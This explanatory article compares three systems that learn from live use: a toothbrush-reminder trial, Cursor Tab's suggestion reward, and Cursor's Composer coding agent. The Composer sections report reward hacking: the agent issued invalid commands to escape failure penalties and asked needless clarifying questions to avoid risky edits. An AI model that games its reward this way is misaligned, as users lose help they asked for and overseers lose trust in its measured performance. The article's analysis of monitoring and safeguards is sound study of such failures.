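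In a follow-up trial, the system always sends a prompt with probability 0.5 and learns only when to send it. It sets the time to

**predicted brushing time − α × uncertainty**

where α controls how cautious it is. With α = 1, a prediction of 7:30 and an uncertainty of 40 minutes, the prompt arrives at 6:50. This is an easier problem for a learner with little data. The toothbrush records the time of brushing whether or not the system sent a prompt, so the system can learn a person's routine without trying out different prompt times.

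In tests on the first trial's records, a simple linear model predicted brushing times better than a decision tree or a neural network. Among the first 20 people to finish the new trial, the scheduled time fell within the three hours before brushing in 59% of the periods with brushing, compared with 49% for the times participants gave. The improvement was not significant for windows of one or two hours. People with very irregular routines may not benefit. These figures measure only timing, not how well anyone brushed.

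### A calendar that no algorithm can shorten

At two decisions a day, 10,000 decisions from one person would take almost 14 years. A faster computer would not help, because the algorithm has to wait for the person to brush.

Recruiting more people provides more data but does not shorten the time needed to observe long-term effects. If 5,500 people joined on the same day, they would supply data on 11,000 decisions by the evening, but as with machines running in parallel, none of those decisions could use the others' results. The data would also show only how people respond on their first day. Researchers would have to wait until the tenth week to see whether prompts still work then, after people have received dozens of others. A better algorithm might need fewer participants or make fewer poor decisions, but it would not shorten that wait.

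The rules for clinical trials add another delay. The researchers had to register the algorithm in advance and avoid major changes during the trial, so others could tell exactly what the trial had tested. The algorithm could update its policy every week, but the researchers had to wait for the next trial to correct the timing of the prompts. That trial is due to include 230 people and finish in September 2027, according to Tundra Space's *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*.

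### A code editor with 400 million requests a day

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit each time they type a character or move the cursor. If the programmer presses the Tab key, the editor makes the suggested change. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. They trained it to make fewer unwanted suggestions, using a reward that they illustrate with a simplified version:

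| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| Programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| Model shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. The model should therefore show a suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance and withhold one with a 10% chance. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

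The training method needs data from the version of the model that it is improving, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects their responses. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which at 400 million requests a day covers roughly 25 to 33 million requests. Cursor can collect new data for every update, whereas training the robot arms meant reusing the same few seconds of practice many times because new practice was slow to collect.

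The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate (C# Corner, *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning*, September 2025). If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. The benefit was fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions fell by about 30%. The figures do not show whether programmers finished their work faster.

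### A coding agent that avoided penalties by doing less

Cursor later applied a similar approach to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can simulate a programmer's computer fairly accurately, but can't simulate the programmer as well. Training on live use means they don't have to simulate either.

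Each cycle takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of *tokens*, the small pieces of text that the model reads and writes, and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model and runs a set of tests, including its own CursorBench. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. The live training increased the measure of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and made responses 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, but a busy service can measure such small changes quickly. If half of all edits normally stay in the code, about 30,000 independent edits per version would be enough to detect a relative increase of 2.28%. Detecting a saving of that size at a chiller plant could take years.

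The training also taught Composer two ways of avoiding penalties. The first was to issue invalid commands for reading files or running programs when it would probably fail a task. Training made failed attempts less likely in future, but Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so those examples had no such effect. Cursor corrected this by including them as negative examples.

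In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it did not write. Suppose a good edit earns 1, a bad edit earns −1 and a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so asking a question earns more, even if the user's request was clear.

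Some questions are useful, but the reward did not discourage Composer from asking too many. Jackson and colleagues report that its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the problem while monitoring the model and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but they do not give the new formula. Like the quadrotor learner that only repeats its starting setting, an agent that never edits makes no bad edits, so a count of bad edits alone would have shown an improvement.

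Cursor Tab also receives a reward of zero for doing nothing, but its designers wanted it to make fewer suggestions. The number of accepted suggestions stayed roughly the same, which indicates that the model mostly removed unwanted ones. A harsher penalty for rejected suggestions could have made the model withhold too many. With a reward of 0.25 for an accepted suggestion and −0.75 for a rejected one, it would withhold any suggestion with less than a 75% chance of acceptance.

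Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes this kind of cheating easier to detect, because real users notice when an agent fails to help them. Users do notice some failures, but a clarifying question can look considerate, and each user sees only their own conversations. Only monitoring across many users revealed the falling editing rate. Avoiding live training would not prevent cheating, since Cursor also reports unexpected cheating in the artificial tasks it used to train Composer 2.5.

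### How far a bad update can spread

Because Cursor has so much data, learning from few examples matters less than getting feedback that reflects what users want and catching mistakes quickly.

| | Oralytics | Cursor Tab | Composer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | About 11,000 decisions in ten months | Over 400 million requests a day | Billions of tokens per cycle |
| Time between updates | One week | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours |
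| Main feedback | Brushing time and pressure | Accepted and rejected suggestions | Edits kept, users' replies |
| Safeguards | Probability limits, fallbacks, daily checks by staff | None described | Tests before release, monitoring |

A bad weekly update in Oralytics would affect about 350 decisions before the next update, while a bad version of Cursor Tab could handle about 30 million requests in less than two hours. Faster updates allow faster corrections, but only if someone notices the fault.

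Composer's tests are best suited to catching sudden failures. If each version made edits 1% less often than the one before, no single comparison would look alarming, but after a week of releases every five hours, the editing rate would have fallen by almost 30%. Engineers need to compare new versions with much older ones to catch such a decline. Cursor does not describe an automatic return to an earlier version in either of its accounts, or say how long a fault lasted before the company found it.

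For Composer, "safe" in practice means that a new version shows no significant decline on Cursor's tests, which is a weaker standard than a limit on harm. Cursor doesn't publish counts of damaging commands or of security flaws in accepted code. It does measure whether edits stay in the code, but this can't replace those counts, because a faulty edit may stay until somebody finds the fault.

Feedback for Composer may also become slower. Most users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work alone for several hours. Users will then judge finished work instead of single edits, which should make each response more informative. Cursor can still collect many responses in parallel, but it will have to wait for tasks to finish before it learns whether an update helped.
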